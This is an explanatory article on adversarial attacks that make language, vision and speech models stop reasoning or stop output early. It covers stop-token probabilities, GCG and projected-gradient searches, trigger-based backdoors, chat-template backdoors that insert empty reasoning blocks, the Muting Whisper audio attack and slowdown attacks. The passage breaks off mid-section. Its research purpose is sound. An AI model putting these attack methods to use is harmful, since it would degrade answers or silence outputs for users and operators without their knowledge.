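# Attacks that make a language model stop reasoning early

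## How does a reasoning model know when to stop?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text. Many such models write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer a question. A *reasoning model* is one whose developers trained it to write a long chain of thought in a marked block before answering. The extra text tends to help on hard problems in mathematics, science and programming. The reasoning ends when the model produces one particular symbol, so an attacker who can make that symbol more likely can end the reasoning early. The user may then receive an answer with no reasoning, an answer based on unfinished reasoning, or nothing usable.

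A typical language model stops reasoning by choosing a symbol that marks the end, in the same way as it chooses every word. It has no separate part that judges whether it has reasoned enough.

### One token at a time

Models read and write *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from one run to the next, go through a single step of writing. The model takes all the text so far, called the context, and condenses it into a list of numbers, h. For each token i in the vocabulary it then computes a raw score, zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ, where wᵢ and bᵢ are numbers that training fixed for that token. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

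pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A procedure called the decoder picks one token and adds it to the end of the text, and then the whole computation starts again on the longer text.

The *end-of-sequence token*, or EOS, is one of a few vocabulary entries that do not stand for words, and it marks the end of the whole output. *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (2023) explains that developers usually train models on samples that end with such a token, so a model learns to predict the end of a text as it learns to predict anything else in it. The model writes until the decoder picks EOS or the text reaches a length limit, without setting the length beforehand. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) formalizes this by adding one symbol to the vocabulary and defining the length of an output as the first step at which that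 symbol appears.

Nothing in the procedure guarantees that the model will produce the token that ends its reasoning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes small models from the Qwen family that, on some prompts, never produced it and went on reasoning indefinitely. The evaluators had to force them to stop reasoning after 32,000 tokens. An attacker who wants an early stop uses the same mechanism to make the model produce the token too soon.

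How much an attacker must raise the score of the end-of-sequence token (EOS) depends on the decoder. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token. *Sampling* draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, which Aboulalaâ compares to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces of unequal length. In a worked example from Hydari and Iqbal, four candidate tokens have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which give probabilities of about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent. Their candidates are actions of a customer-service system, but if the fourth were EOS, sampling would stop at this step about one time in fifty, while greedy decoding would always continue.

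If an attacker raises the EOS score by 2, to 1.0, and leaves the other scores unchanged, the probability of EOS rises to about 13 percent, so sampling stops about one time in eight. Greedy decoding still picks another token. Once the EOS score exceeds 2.5, greedy decoding also stops, on every run.

So against greedy decoding a near miss gains the attacker nothing at that step: the stop token has to overtake the leading candidate. Against sampling, small gains accumulate. If EOS had a steady 2 percent chance at every step, only about 13 outputs in 100 would get past 100 tokens. (No real model has a steady chance of this kind. The probability is normally tiny in mid-sentence and high after a finished answer.)

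Operators also adjust the probabilities before the draw. The temperature setting divides every score by a constant before the softmax. At a temperature of 2, the share of EOS, the fourth candidate in the example, rises from 2 to 8 percent, and at 0.5 it falls to a tenth of a percent. Top-p sampling, another common setting, keeps only the most probable tokens, as many as it takes to reach a chosen total probability. With that total at 95 percent, the first three candidates reach it and EOS is dropped. After the attacker's change EOS would stay in, so a modest change in its score can take a stop token from impossible to fairly likely.

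### Two layouts for reasoning and answer

The older arrangement relies on the prompt to make the model reason before it answers. In *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) instructed models that take both images and text to write at least three sentences of reasons before inferring an answer. The output then has a *rationale*, followed by a sentence that gives the answer in a set form, and then the end-of-sequence token (EOS). No special token separates the rationale from the answer, so a model can skip the rationale by starting with the answer sentence.

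A reasoning model has two stop tokens. The *end-of-thinking token*, often written ‹/think›, closes the reasoning and opens the answer, and the end-of-sequence token (EOS) ends the whole output. *To Think or Not to Think* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues) writes the layout as a start-of-thinking token, the reasoning, an end-of-thinking token and the final answer. *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (Koh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls the two stretches the reasoning phase and the answering phase.

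A reasoning model chooses the end-of-thinking token based on its probability, as it does any other token. *ThinkBrake* (2025) proposes a method for shortening reasoning that compares this token's probability with that of the most probable other token at the end of each sentence. Reasoning ends when the end-of-thinking token is the most probable. The method also ends it somewhat earlier, when the end-of-thinking token is only slightly less probable than the other token.

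The model does not always write the markers itself. They can also come from the *chat template*, a program that arranges a conversation's messages into a sequence of tokens in the model's input format. When thinking is switched on, the template of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a reasoning model that *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) uses as an example, ends the input with the opening marker, so the model's first token is already part of the reasoning. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a template that switches thinking off by supplying an opening and a closing marker with nothing between them. The model was trained on examples of this form, so it goes straight to the answer.

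Operators have good reason to control how long a model reasons, since long reasoning takes time and money. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes three modes, from no thinking to the maximum. Qwen3 also lets the user set a thinking budget. When the reasoning reaches that length, the software halts it, inserts a sentence about limited time and the marker that closes the reasoning, and lets the model answer. When an operator deliberately shortens reasoning, it is called *early exit*. An attack works in much the same way but differs in who causes the early stop and who benefits from it.

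Some models that take images, video or sound now have marked reasoning too. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) compares 21 such open models, 13 of which have an official thinking mode. An attacker who uses a picture or a recording may therefore face a model with or without marked reasoning.

### Why the answer depends on the text before it

Every token that the decoder picks becomes part of the context for the next one. For a question x, a chain of thought r and an answer a, the probability of the whole output splits into two factors:

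P(r, a | x) = P(r | x) · P(a | x, r)

An early stop disturbs the second factor. The model computes the answer from the question and whatever part of r is in the context, so cutting r short leaves it with less information. It draws on this text through *attention*, the operation that combines information from earlier positions when the model scores the next token. Attention can reach any intermediate result already in the text, but the model has to work out a missing one while producing the answer, and on a question with several steps it may well fail.

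Some sentences in a chain may not affect the answer. On an easy question, the model may give the same answer with or without r. The harm from a cut depends largely on which part is removed, and should be greatest when the deciding evidence comes last.

A model that loses part of its reasoning will often answer anyway. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* states that the ability to answer from incomplete thinking emerged without explicit training, once the model had learned to respond both with and without a chain of thought. This ability makes thinking budgets workable, but it also means that a user who sees only the final answer may have no sign that the reasoning was cut short.

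### Suppression, truncation and interruption

Suppose someone asks what ten pens cost if each pen is 3 euros and every fifth pen is free. The right answer is 24 euros. The table shows four invented outputs.

| Outcome | Reasoning that the model writes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | Ten pens at 3 euros come to 30 euros. The first five include a free pen, which takes off 3. The second five include another, which takes off 3 more. | 24 euros |
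| Suppression | None | 30 euros |
| Truncation | Ten pens at 3 euros come to 30 euros. The first five include a free pen, which takes off 3. | 27 euros |
| Interruption | Ten pens at 3 euros come to 30 euros. | None |

In *suppression*, the model answers without writing any reasoning. In *truncation*, it starts to reason but stops before it has finished. In *interruption*, generation ends without a usable answer. For a reasoning model, suppression happens when it produces the end-of-thinking token at the very start, and truncation happens when it produces that token too soon. Interruption happens when it produces an early EOS token, either inside the reasoning or directly after it, where the answer should begin. A prompted rationale has no end-of-thinking token for the attacker to target, so suppression means getting the model to write the answer sentence first.

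These terms describe the form of the output, and a suppressed answer can still be correct. A model might well solve the pens problem on its first attempt.

An empty reasoning block does not prove suppression in the sense used here, because the reasoning may have moved into the visible response. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) checked whether the visible text before the final answer contained a step of inference, such as a calculation or an elimination. They found that models often still write such steps after the user switches thinking mode off. Truncation is also hard to establish. Koh and colleagues distinguish an end-of-thinking token that the model generates from one that software inserts, and the model may keep reasoning after an inserted token.

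### Who might attack, and what they control

The attacker may control an image or a sound that the model reads. Wang and colleagues assume the attacker can alter a user's picture but not the question, and they limit the change to each pixel to a fixed amount, the *perturbation budget*, small enough that a person would not notice. An attack on a recording would limit the change to each audio sample in the same way. The model turns the picture or sound into numbers that enter its context beside the text, so a slight change to either can shift the score of every candidate token, including stop tokens. Their attack stops the rationale in order to cause a wrong answer. An attacker who wanted no answer at all, for example to keep a model from describing a certain picture, would target EOS instead.

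Some attackers control part of the prompt. Zhu and colleagues consider an attacker who appends a string of tokens to the user's question so that the model skips its reasoning. The attacker wants a worse answer but doesn't need a particular wrong one. Users seldom have a reason to spoil their own answers, so the attacker is more likely to be a third party whose text reaches the prompt another way, such as through a web page or document that the model retrieves.

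Whether the input is a picture, a sound or a prompt, an attack depends heavily on the attacker's access to the model. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has the model's weights (the numbers set in training) and its gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. He can then search for an input step by step, guided by a loss function, which measures how far the output is from the one he wants. In a *black-box attack*, he has neither weights nor gradients, but he can prepare the string on a similar open model and hope that it also works on the target. Zhu and colleagues include this method in their plan.

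An attacker with access to the training data can plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that occurs only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. Zhu and colleagues train a model on ordinary questions paired with full reasoning, mixed with questions that contain the trigger and are paired with an empty reasoning block and an answer. The model then skips its reasoning when the trigger appears and reasons normally otherwise. The aim is again a worse answer, but only when the attacker uses the trigger, which makes the fault hard to find by ordinary testing.

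The simplest attack is to edit the chat template so that it writes an empty reasoning block into the input. The attacker then does not need to make a stop token more likely. Zhu and colleagues edit templates this way to demonstrate the weakness, but they consider it impractical as an attack because the template would have to be changed after deployment. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this, since its attacker changes the template before deployment. Volunteers repackage many openly released models into single files that hold both weights and template, and anyone can download such a file, change the template and publish the result. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, held over 1.8 million files in the most common of these formats in April 2026. The paper's altered templates insert hidden instructions when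 a trigger phrase appears, and none was designed to stop reasoning. But a template could insert an empty reasoning block on the same trigger, which would worsen the answers without changing the weights.

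## How can an attacker bring the stop forward?

An attacker who cannot edit the chat template or the training data can only change the input. The attacker needs an image, a sound or a string of text that makes the stop token likely where the model would otherwise continue writing. Finding one is an optimisation problem, and the methods for solving it come from older attacks on neural networks.

### The objective

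Let x be the original input, δ the attacker's change to it, and y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ the tokens that the model has written before step t. The attacker looks for the δ that maximises

log P(yₜ = stop | x + δ, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

within some limit on δ, such as a perturbation budget. For text, x + δ simply means the prompt with some extra tokens.

The token and step the attacker targets determine whether the result is suppression, truncation or interruption. The first step is the easiest to target because the model has written nothing yet. To target a later step, the attacker has to assume some typical preceding text or spread the objective over several steps, because changing the input by δ may also change what the model writes before that step.

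Taking the logarithm leaves the best δ unchanged and makes the search much easier to start. When the stop token's score rises slightly, its probability p rises at a rate of p(1 − p), and log p rises at a rate of 1 − p. If p is 0.001, the first rate is about 0.001 and the second is 0.999, so a search on p itself would begin with almost no gradient to follow. The gradient of log p also pushes down every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability, so most of the push falls on the leading candidate.

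The score before normalisation is called the *logit*. If the attacker raises the stop token's logit by an amount g and the other logits stay where they were, the new probability is

p′ = p · exp(g) / (1 − p + p · exp(g))

If a stop token has a probability of 0.001, raising its logit by 5 multiplies its odds by about 148 and brings its probability to about 0.13. Raising the logit by 7 instead multiplies the odds by about 1,097 and brings the probability to about 0.52.

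Under greedy decoding, a gain of 7 is always enough here, because no other token can have more than the remaining 0.48. A gain of 5 is enough only if the most likely other token had a probability below about 0.15 before the attack. This is plausible at the start of a sentence, where many words could come next. In the middle of a phrase, one word often has most of the probability, and then the model continues.

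When the model samples its tokens, a gain of 5 stops about one run in eight at that step. If the attacker can hold the stopping probability at 0.13 at each step, half of all runs will stop within five steps and three quarters within ten. A gain of 7 at a single step still lets nearly half the runs continue. The attacker needs a gain of almost 10 to stop 95 percent of runs at one step.

### Searching for a picture or a sound

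Pixels and audio samples are numbers that the attacker can raise or lower a little, so he can follow the gradient directly. The usual method is *projected gradient descent*. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) writes it for image classifiers, with a loss that measures how wrong the classification is. With the stop-token objective in place of that loss, one step is

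δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(gradient of log P(stop)))

The attacker usually starts from the unchanged image, though *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library of such attacks, starts by adding random noise within the budget. He runs the model forwards to get the probability of the stop token, then backwards to find whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise that probability. He then changes every pixel by the same small amount α in the direction that raises it. Finally, the clipping step reduces any change that exceeds the budget, and the process repeats.

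Suppose that brightness runs from 0 to 255, the budget is 4 and the step is 1. A pixel at 100 whose gradient stays positive goes to 101, 102, 103 and 104, and then stays at 104. If the gradient changes sign later on, the pixel comes back down. (The procedure as written climbs, in spite of its name. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) points out that attackers commonly use the name anyway.)

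A change nobody can see can add 5 or 7 to the stop token's logit because an image has so many pixels. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers. Suppose that changing one of them by one level shifts the logit by only 0.00001 on average. If every number moves 4 levels in whichever direction raises the logit, the shifts add up to about 6. This estimate treats the model as linear, which holds only for small changes, so the attacker recomputes the gradient at every step. *Stop Walking in Circles!* mentions thousands of iterations for strong attacks.

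The image attack on prompted rationales by Wang and colleagues needs a different loss, since a prompted rationale has no closing token.

### Searching for text

There is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog", so an attacker cannot make arbitrarily small changes to text. The attacker could instead try optimising the *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, and then choosing the real token with the closest embedding.

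Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, optimised an embedding to prolong reasoning rather than stop it early. The embedding made a reasoning model run to its 4,000-token limit on all 50 school mathematics problems tested, compared with 2 percent without the attack. When they replaced the embedding with the nearest real token, the effect vanished because that token was too far from the embedding, and the loss generally returned to its level before optimisation. They then built the embedding into the model's weights as a backdoor, which an attacker who controls only a prompt cannot do.

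The standard method is *greedy coordinate gradient search* (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses the gradient to guess which single-token swaps might help, then tests those guesses on the model. *ADAPT* (2026) explains how GCG gets this gradient. A model normally looks up a token's embedding in a table, and a lookup has no gradient. Multiplying the table by a *one-hot vector*, a list with a 1 in the token's place and zeros everywhere else, gives the same embedding and does have a gradient. GCG uses that gradient to estimate how the loss would change if each token in the vocabulary were swapped into each position in the string.

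One round then goes as follows, with the settings that *Talking Nonsense* (2024) used for a string of 20 tokens:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for all 20 positions. For an early stop, the loss would be the negative of log P(stop).
2. At each position, list the 256 tokens that the gradient marks as most promising.
3. Draw 256 candidate strings at random, each of which differs from the current string by one token from these lists.
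4. Run the model on every candidate and compute its actual loss.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and start again, for 1,000 rounds.

The fourth step is needed because the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and swapping a token is a large one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a string of 20 has about two million possible single swaps. That is far too many to test in every round, so the attack uses the gradient to make a shortlist and the exact loss to choose from it. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the gradient with a prediction that takes less compute and keeps the rest of the method, on the grounds that errors in the shortlist matter less when the final choice is based on the exact loss.

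GCG's predecessor, AutoPrompt, picked one position in advance and looked for a better token there. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) attributes much of GCG's improvement to considering all positions in every round, which takes the same amount of computation. The search still takes a lot of computation. In *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), 700 rounds with 700 candidates each required roughly 490,700 runs of the model. An attacker who wants a suffix like those of Zhu and colleagues, which make a model skip its reasoning, has to search through discrete tokens in this way, while an attacker who uses a picture can adjust every pixel at once.

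### A sound that silences a speech recogniser

The clearest demonstration of the stop-token objective comes from speech recognition. Whisper is a family of OpenAI models that transcribe recorded speech. One part of the model converts the sound into numbers, and another writes the transcript token by token until it produces EOS. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) looked for a short sound that would make EOS the first token, so that the transcript would be empty.

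They wanted one sound that works in front of any recording, because a speaker can't stop to compute a new one before each sentence. So they maximised the product of the EOS probabilities over a whole set of recordings:

P(y₁ = EOS | sound + recording 1) × P(y₁ = EOS | sound + recording 2) × …

where "+" means that the sound plays first and the speech follows. After taking logarithms this is a sum of terms like the objective above, with t = 1. The sound lasts 0.64 seconds, which at 16,000 samples a second makes 10,240 numbers for the attacker to choose. Raina and colleagues fixed the model's weights and adjusted only these numbers by gradient descent, clamping each to at most 0.02 in size after every step, as in projected gradient descent. That limit kept the sound quieter than typical speech. It probably resembles static, a judgement they base on its spectrum. The training took between half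 an hour and about eight hours on one graphics processor, depending on the size of the model.

The researchers trained a separate sound for each of eight Whisper models on about five hours of audiobook recordings, then tested it on 2,939 other recordings from the same collection. Each sound produced an empty transcript for between 97.8 and 99.7 percent of them. The average transcript fell from about 18 words to less than one, while random noise of the same length had no effect. On three other collections, including TED talks and BBC broadcasts, the rate stayed above 90 percent. It fell further when the researchers asked the multilingual models to translate foreign speech instead of transcribing English. The smallest model's sound still worked on at least 94 percent of recordings, but the medium model's sound produced empty output for only 10.5 percent of the French ones.

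The attack failed mostly on long utterances. Without the added sound, transcripts of the recordings it failed to silence averaged between 31 and 79 words, depending on the model, compared with about 17 for those it silenced. Even when the attack failed, it made transcripts much shorter. For the smallest multilingual model, they fell from about 75 words to 11, and almost all the errors were missing words rather than wrong or invented ones. Raina and colleagues also measured how strongly the first token depended on each part of the audio. The added sound had far more influence than the speech in successful attacks, while the speech had more influence in failures. Longer speech may reduce the effect of a short added sound, but the evidence is limited because there were only between 9 and 65 failures per model, and nobody varied the length of the speech while holding everything else fixed.

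Sounds trained on the tiny and medium Whisper models silenced none of the recordings on models of other sizes. Raina and colleagues attribute this to EOS having no real sound. A word like "zoo" sounds the same regardless of the model, so different models place it in a similar relation to other words, but each model places EOS differently. Their measurements support this for most pairs of models, but not for the multilingual tiny and medium models, where EOS differs less than the average word does and the attack still didn't transfer. A single sound trained on three English-only models together worked on two of them, 98 and 99 percent of the time, and never on the third. An attacker therefore needs to know which model is in use and to have its weights, which anyone can download for Whisper.

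*Muting Whisper* attacks Whisper, a transcription model that writes no chain of thought. The result is an interruption in the sense used here, but it doesn't show how missing reasoning affects an answer. It does show that an input can raise a stop token's probability from almost zero to nearly one, across thousands of recordings the attacker had never heard.

Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, tested how quiet and short the attack sound could be. On two small English models, they could lower the amplitude limit from 0.02 to about 0.005 and the length to about 0.4 seconds before the effect weakened much. They also relaxed the objective to raise the probability of EOS at each of the first few tokens, not just the first. This objective is close to what an attacker would want for truncation, but the results are hard to use. The optimisation did not converge on the larger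 model. The paper also reports that 99.5 percent of that model's transcripts were empty and that their average length was about the same as without an attack, which cannot both be right.

### Newer speech models

Whisper is small by current standards. Later speech models join a speech encoder to a full language model, so the user can ask for a transcript, a translation or an answer to a question about the recording. In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) applied the same objective to two of these models, Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech, which are about nine times the size of the largest Whisper model in the earlier experiments.

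The 0.64-second sound failed on both. A longer one worked, as the table shows for greedy decoding.

| Length of the sound | Qwen2-Audio, empty outputs | Granite-Speech, empty outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 seconds | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| 1.6 seconds | 95.5% | 74.0% |
| 3.2 seconds | 100.0% | 98.5% |
| 6.4 seconds | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The attack worked much less well on one of the models when the decoder used beam search. *Beam search* keeps several partial outputs, five in this case, and chooses among them by their overall score. With it, the 3.2-second sound still silenced Qwen2-Audio on 99.9 percent of recordings, but Granite-Speech on only 46 percent. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to Granite-Speech's default settings, which favour longer outputs when the decoder compares candidates. The decoder may therefore choose a longer output over an empty one even when EOS is the most probable first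 token.

The sound for Qwen2-Audio also worked when the instruction changed. Ma and colleagues trained it with a request to transcribe English. On the same test recordings, it silenced the model on 99.7 percent of requests for a French translation and 97 percent of requests to identify the speaker's gender. The rate dropped to 74 percent when the model was asked to transcribe German speech.

They then trained sounds to act only on some speakers, by setting EOS as the target for one group and the normal transcript for the other. One such sound silenced 92 percent of the recordings by women and 15 percent of those by men. Another silenced 93 percent of Chinese recordings and no English ones. So the attacker can tie an early stop to a property of the speech that follows, if the model can detect that property. Training all of these sounds required the target model's weights, and Ma and colleagues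 leave the black-box case open. As with Whisper, the attack ends the whole output and does not act on a chain of thought.

### Pushing the same probability down

Some attackers instead use a *slowdown attack*, which makes a model write far more than it needs to. This wastes the operator's money and delays other users. One way to do this is to make the stop tokens less likely.

Si, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, did so for reasoning models with what they call the delayed-termination loss. For a long sample output y of |y| tokens, it is

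L = (1/|y|) · Σₜ [P(yₜ = EOS) + P(yₜ = end-of-thinking)]

The attacker minimises L, which makes both stop tokens less likely on average over the whole output. An early-stop attack uses the same quantities with the sign reversed. But an early-stop attack only needs the model to choose the stop token once, at any step before the reasoning is finished, while a slowdown attack has to prevent that at every step. Under sampling, even a tiny chance per token adds up over a long output.

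Si and colleagues used GCG to find ten tokens to append to each question. On school mathematics problems with greedy decoding, average reasoning length grew from 574 to 1,914 tokens in one small model and from 169 to 1,531 in another. Ten random tokens did not lengthen the reasoning in either model. With sampling, it still grew about threefold in the first model and eightfold in the second. The answers were no less accurate, though the test had only 50 problems. The attack combined the delayed-termination loss with two other terms. One rewards imitating a long sample solution, and the other rewards words such as "Wait" that open a new line of reasoning. The results are therefore good evidence that a short suffix can postpone the end-of-thinking token, but weaker evidence that targeting the stop tokens alone would do so.

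*Hidden Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does the same with images, altering them so that a model answers normally and then keeps producing special tokens that the user never sees. Its loss includes the average logit of EOS over all positions. Penalising the logit, rather than the probability as Si and colleagues do, keeps pushing the logit down even after the probability has fallen close to zero. On one model, the average output rose from 80 tokens to 1,543, of which the user saw about 160. Here too, the loss had other parts, including one that directly rewards the invisible tokens.

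Slowdown attacks have a longer history than early-stop attacks on reasoning. In the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace the idea of delaying the end-of-sequence token to attacks on machine translation in 2021 and 2022. They find that slowdown attacks now exist for ordinary language models, reasoning models, models that read images, and agents that act on a computer. They distinguish attacks that draw out relevant but needless text, which they call overthinking, from those that send the model into a loop it may never leave. Most methods for ordinary language models are white-box, which makes commercial systems hard to study. They describe the risks from audio and video as not yet fully explored.

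## What happened when images were used to stop reasoning?

The main experiment with images is the stop-reasoning attack, which Wang and colleagues presented at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2024. They tested it on MiniGPT4, OpenFlamingo and LLaVA-1.5, open models that take images and text as input. These models are now several generations old. None is a reasoning model in the current sense, and they write a rationale only because the prompt asks for one.

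The researchers first asked whether writing out a rationale protects a model against altered pictures. They found that it gives some protection, and designed the stop-reasoning attack to remove that protection.

### Models, questions and search

Wang and colleagues left out commercial models such as GPT-4 because the attack is white-box and outsiders cannot obtain those models' gradients. They used MiniGPT4 with 7 and 13 billion weights, OpenFlamingo with 9 billion and LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion. LLaVA could not reason step by step at first, so it needed extra training before the experiment.

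The questions came from two multiple-choice datasets: A-OKVQA, which contains questions about photographed scenes that require common sense, and ScienceQA, which contains questions from school science lessons. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions it answered correctly with a rationale, since an attacker gains nothing by targeting an answer that is already wrong. Every model therefore starts with 100 percent accuracy on its own set of questions.

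The perturbation budget was 16, so each colour value could change by up to about 6 percent of the brightness range. The search used projected gradient descent, starting from random noise and running for at most 200 iterations. It ended early once the answer was wrong. For the stop-reasoning attack, it ended early only if the wrong answer also appeared in the first sentence.

Generating a full rationale at every iteration would take one run of the model per token. To save time, the researchers fed the model its earlier output and had it predict the next token at every position in a single run. That output goes out of date as the image changes, so they had the model generate a new one every ten iterations. An image that works with this shortcut can still fail during normal generation, so in the final test the model generated its output one token at a time.

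### Three attacks, three losses

The *answer attack* acts only on the letter of the chosen answer. Its loss is the cross-entropy between the model's current prediction and the original letter:

L_answer = −log P(original letter)

The attacker maximises this loss, which is about 0.1 when the model gives the right letter a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 when the probability is 0.1. The attack doesn't specify which wrong letter the model should choose instead.

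The *rationale attack* adds a second term:

L_rationale = KL(new rationale, original rationale) + L_answer

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it compares the model's token probabilities in the rationale before and after the picture is changed. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so maximising it drives the model towards a different rationale.

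The *stop-reasoning attack* replaces that term with one that rewards having no rationale:

L_stop = −CE(output, template) + L_answer

CE is again the cross-entropy. The template is a bare answer sentence, with empty brackets where the answer letter would go, followed by the end-of-sequence token (EOS). Because of the minus sign, maximising the loss makes the template more probable. This extends the stop-token objective from one token to a short sentence.

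The attack mainly suppresses reasoning from the start, since its loss targets the first words of the output. *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) instead describes it as terminating the reasoning prematurely, which suggests that the reasoning begins and is then cut off.

In two of the ten examples in their appendix, Wang and colleagues note that the model stopped before it gave any answer, and they count both as successes. The template's empty brackets may be responsible, since a model that copied it exactly would end without naming a letter, but they do not investigate the cause. The accuracy figures can't show how often this happened, because the scoring accepts only a letter inside a correctly worded answer sentence. A wrong letter, a missing letter and a garbled sentence all count as errors.

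### The accuracies

The table gives the percentage of questions that each model still answered correctly.

| Model and questions | Rationale, stop-reasoning attack | Rationale, answer attack | Rationale, rationale attack | No rationale, answer attack | No rationale, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT4-7B, A-OKVQA | 2.87 | 16.06 | 29.06 | 0.76 | 61.38 |
| MiniGPT4-7B, ScienceQA | 11.20 | 31.51 | 44.40 | 1.17 | 66.28 |
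| MiniGPT4-13B, A-OKVQA | 10.53 | 17.97 | 36.84 | 1.45 | 42.65 |
| MiniGPT4-13B, ScienceQA | 30.89 | 33.78 | 45.69 | 13.75 | 63.64 |
| OpenFlamingo, A-OKVQA | 4.95 | 11.14 | 10.79 | 3.52 | 34.80 |
| OpenFlamingo, ScienceQA | 20.04 | 34.73 | 28.87 | 3.66 | 34.55 |
| LLaVA, A-OKVQA | 12.02 | 36.22 | 21.88 | 0.74 | 92.21 |
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 22.39 | 56.96 | 49.27 | 1.13 | 83.17 |

When the prompt asked for a rationale, the stop-reasoning attack left the models with the fewest correct answers in all eight rows. On A-OKVQA, LLaVA kept 36.22 percent of its correct answers under the answer attack, 21.88 percent under the rationale attack and 12.02 percent under the stop-reasoning attack. For the larger MiniGPT4 on ScienceQA, the stop-reasoning attack beat the answer attack by only about 3 points.

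Under the answer attack on ScienceQA, LLaVA kept 1 percent of its correct answers without a rationale and 57 percent with one. Wang and colleagues call the protection from a rationale marginal, which seems to understate some results, including this one.

When the test was repeated on MiniGPT4 and OpenFlamingo with the budget halved to 8, the stop-reasoning attack was again the most damaging of the three. On A-OKVQA it cut accuracy to 2.68 percent for MiniGPT4 and 6.47 percent for OpenFlamingo, about as low as before. The attack weakened more on ScienceQA, where OpenFlamingo's accuracy rose from 20 to 32 percent.

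Oddly, the answer attack did more damage with the smaller budget, leaving MiniGPT4 with 25.55 percent on ScienceQA, compared with 31.51 percent under the larger budget. Any change to an image that fits within a budget of 8 also fits within 16, so a perfect search would never do worse with the larger budget. The search evidently doesn't always find the most damaging image, so differences of a few points between attacks mean little.

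### Why a rationale gets in the attacker's way

A rationale that correctly describes the picture gives the model evidence for the correct answer letter, and the attacker has to overcome that evidence. Without a rationale, the model has only the question and the picture, and the attacker controls the picture.

The changed rationales fit this account. The answer attack's objective does not include the rationale, yet when the attack succeeded, the rationale had changed in all cases for MiniGPT4, 98 percent for LLaVA and 84 percent for OpenFlamingo. In one example, the attacked model describes a picture of a panda as a monkey wearing sunglasses, then picks the wrong letter. Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to change both the rationale and the answer, which is harder than changing the answer alone.

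The rationale attack worked less well than the answer attack on MiniGPT4, although it might be expected to work better. It left the smaller model with 29.06 percent accuracy on A-OKVQA, compared with 16.06 percent under the answer attack. To find out why, the researchers took 100 A-OKVQA samples from each of three models under the rationale attack and sorted the changes in the rationales by hand. A *key change* alters words that the answer depends on, often the words of the answer itself, while a *trivial change* alters only other words. In their example of a trivial change, the word "books", which gives away the answer, remains while the text around it changes.

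Successful rationale attacks were much more likely to involve a key change. The answer usually stayed correct when the rationale had only trivial changes or none. The loss function, KL divergence, helps explain the failures. It increases with any difference in the text, so the search can raise it by rewording a harmless description without changing the word that decides the answer. To target that word, the attacker would have to know which one it is, and it differs from one rationale to the next. The stop-reasoning attack avoids this problem because it uses the same template for every question.

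This analysis shows that key changes and wrong answers occur together, but not that the changed words caused the wrong answers. A picture that makes a model misidentify a panda as a monkey could change the rationale and the answer independently. Testing whether the rationale affects the answer would require editing the rationale while keeping the picture the same.

A rationale also gave much less protection on an easier task. Wang and colleagues had models classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, into 4, 8 or 16 classes. Even with a rationale, the models got at most 4.19 percent of answers right under the answer attack and at most 0.52 percent under the stop-reasoning attack. Wang and colleagues infer that reasoning hardly affects robustness on tasks that don't require it.

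That explanation doesn't fit all their numbers. Without a rationale or an attack, accuracy on the ImageNet questions fell to between 74 and 85 percent. LLaVA kept 92 percent on A-OKVQA under the same conditions, so by this measure it depended less on its rationale there, yet the rationale protected it far better. Perhaps the protection depends on how much information the rationale adds about the answer. A description of a photograph that ends by naming an animal may add little to the picture itself.

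Reasoning looks less protective in later work. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) reports that chains of thought with visual steps make models more accurate but also more sensitive to perturbed images.

### How much damage came from the missing reasoning?

The stop-reasoning attack suppresses the rationale and also pushes the model away from the correct letter. The second effect causes most of the drop in accuracy to 12 percent. We can roughly separate the two effects using the results without a rationale.

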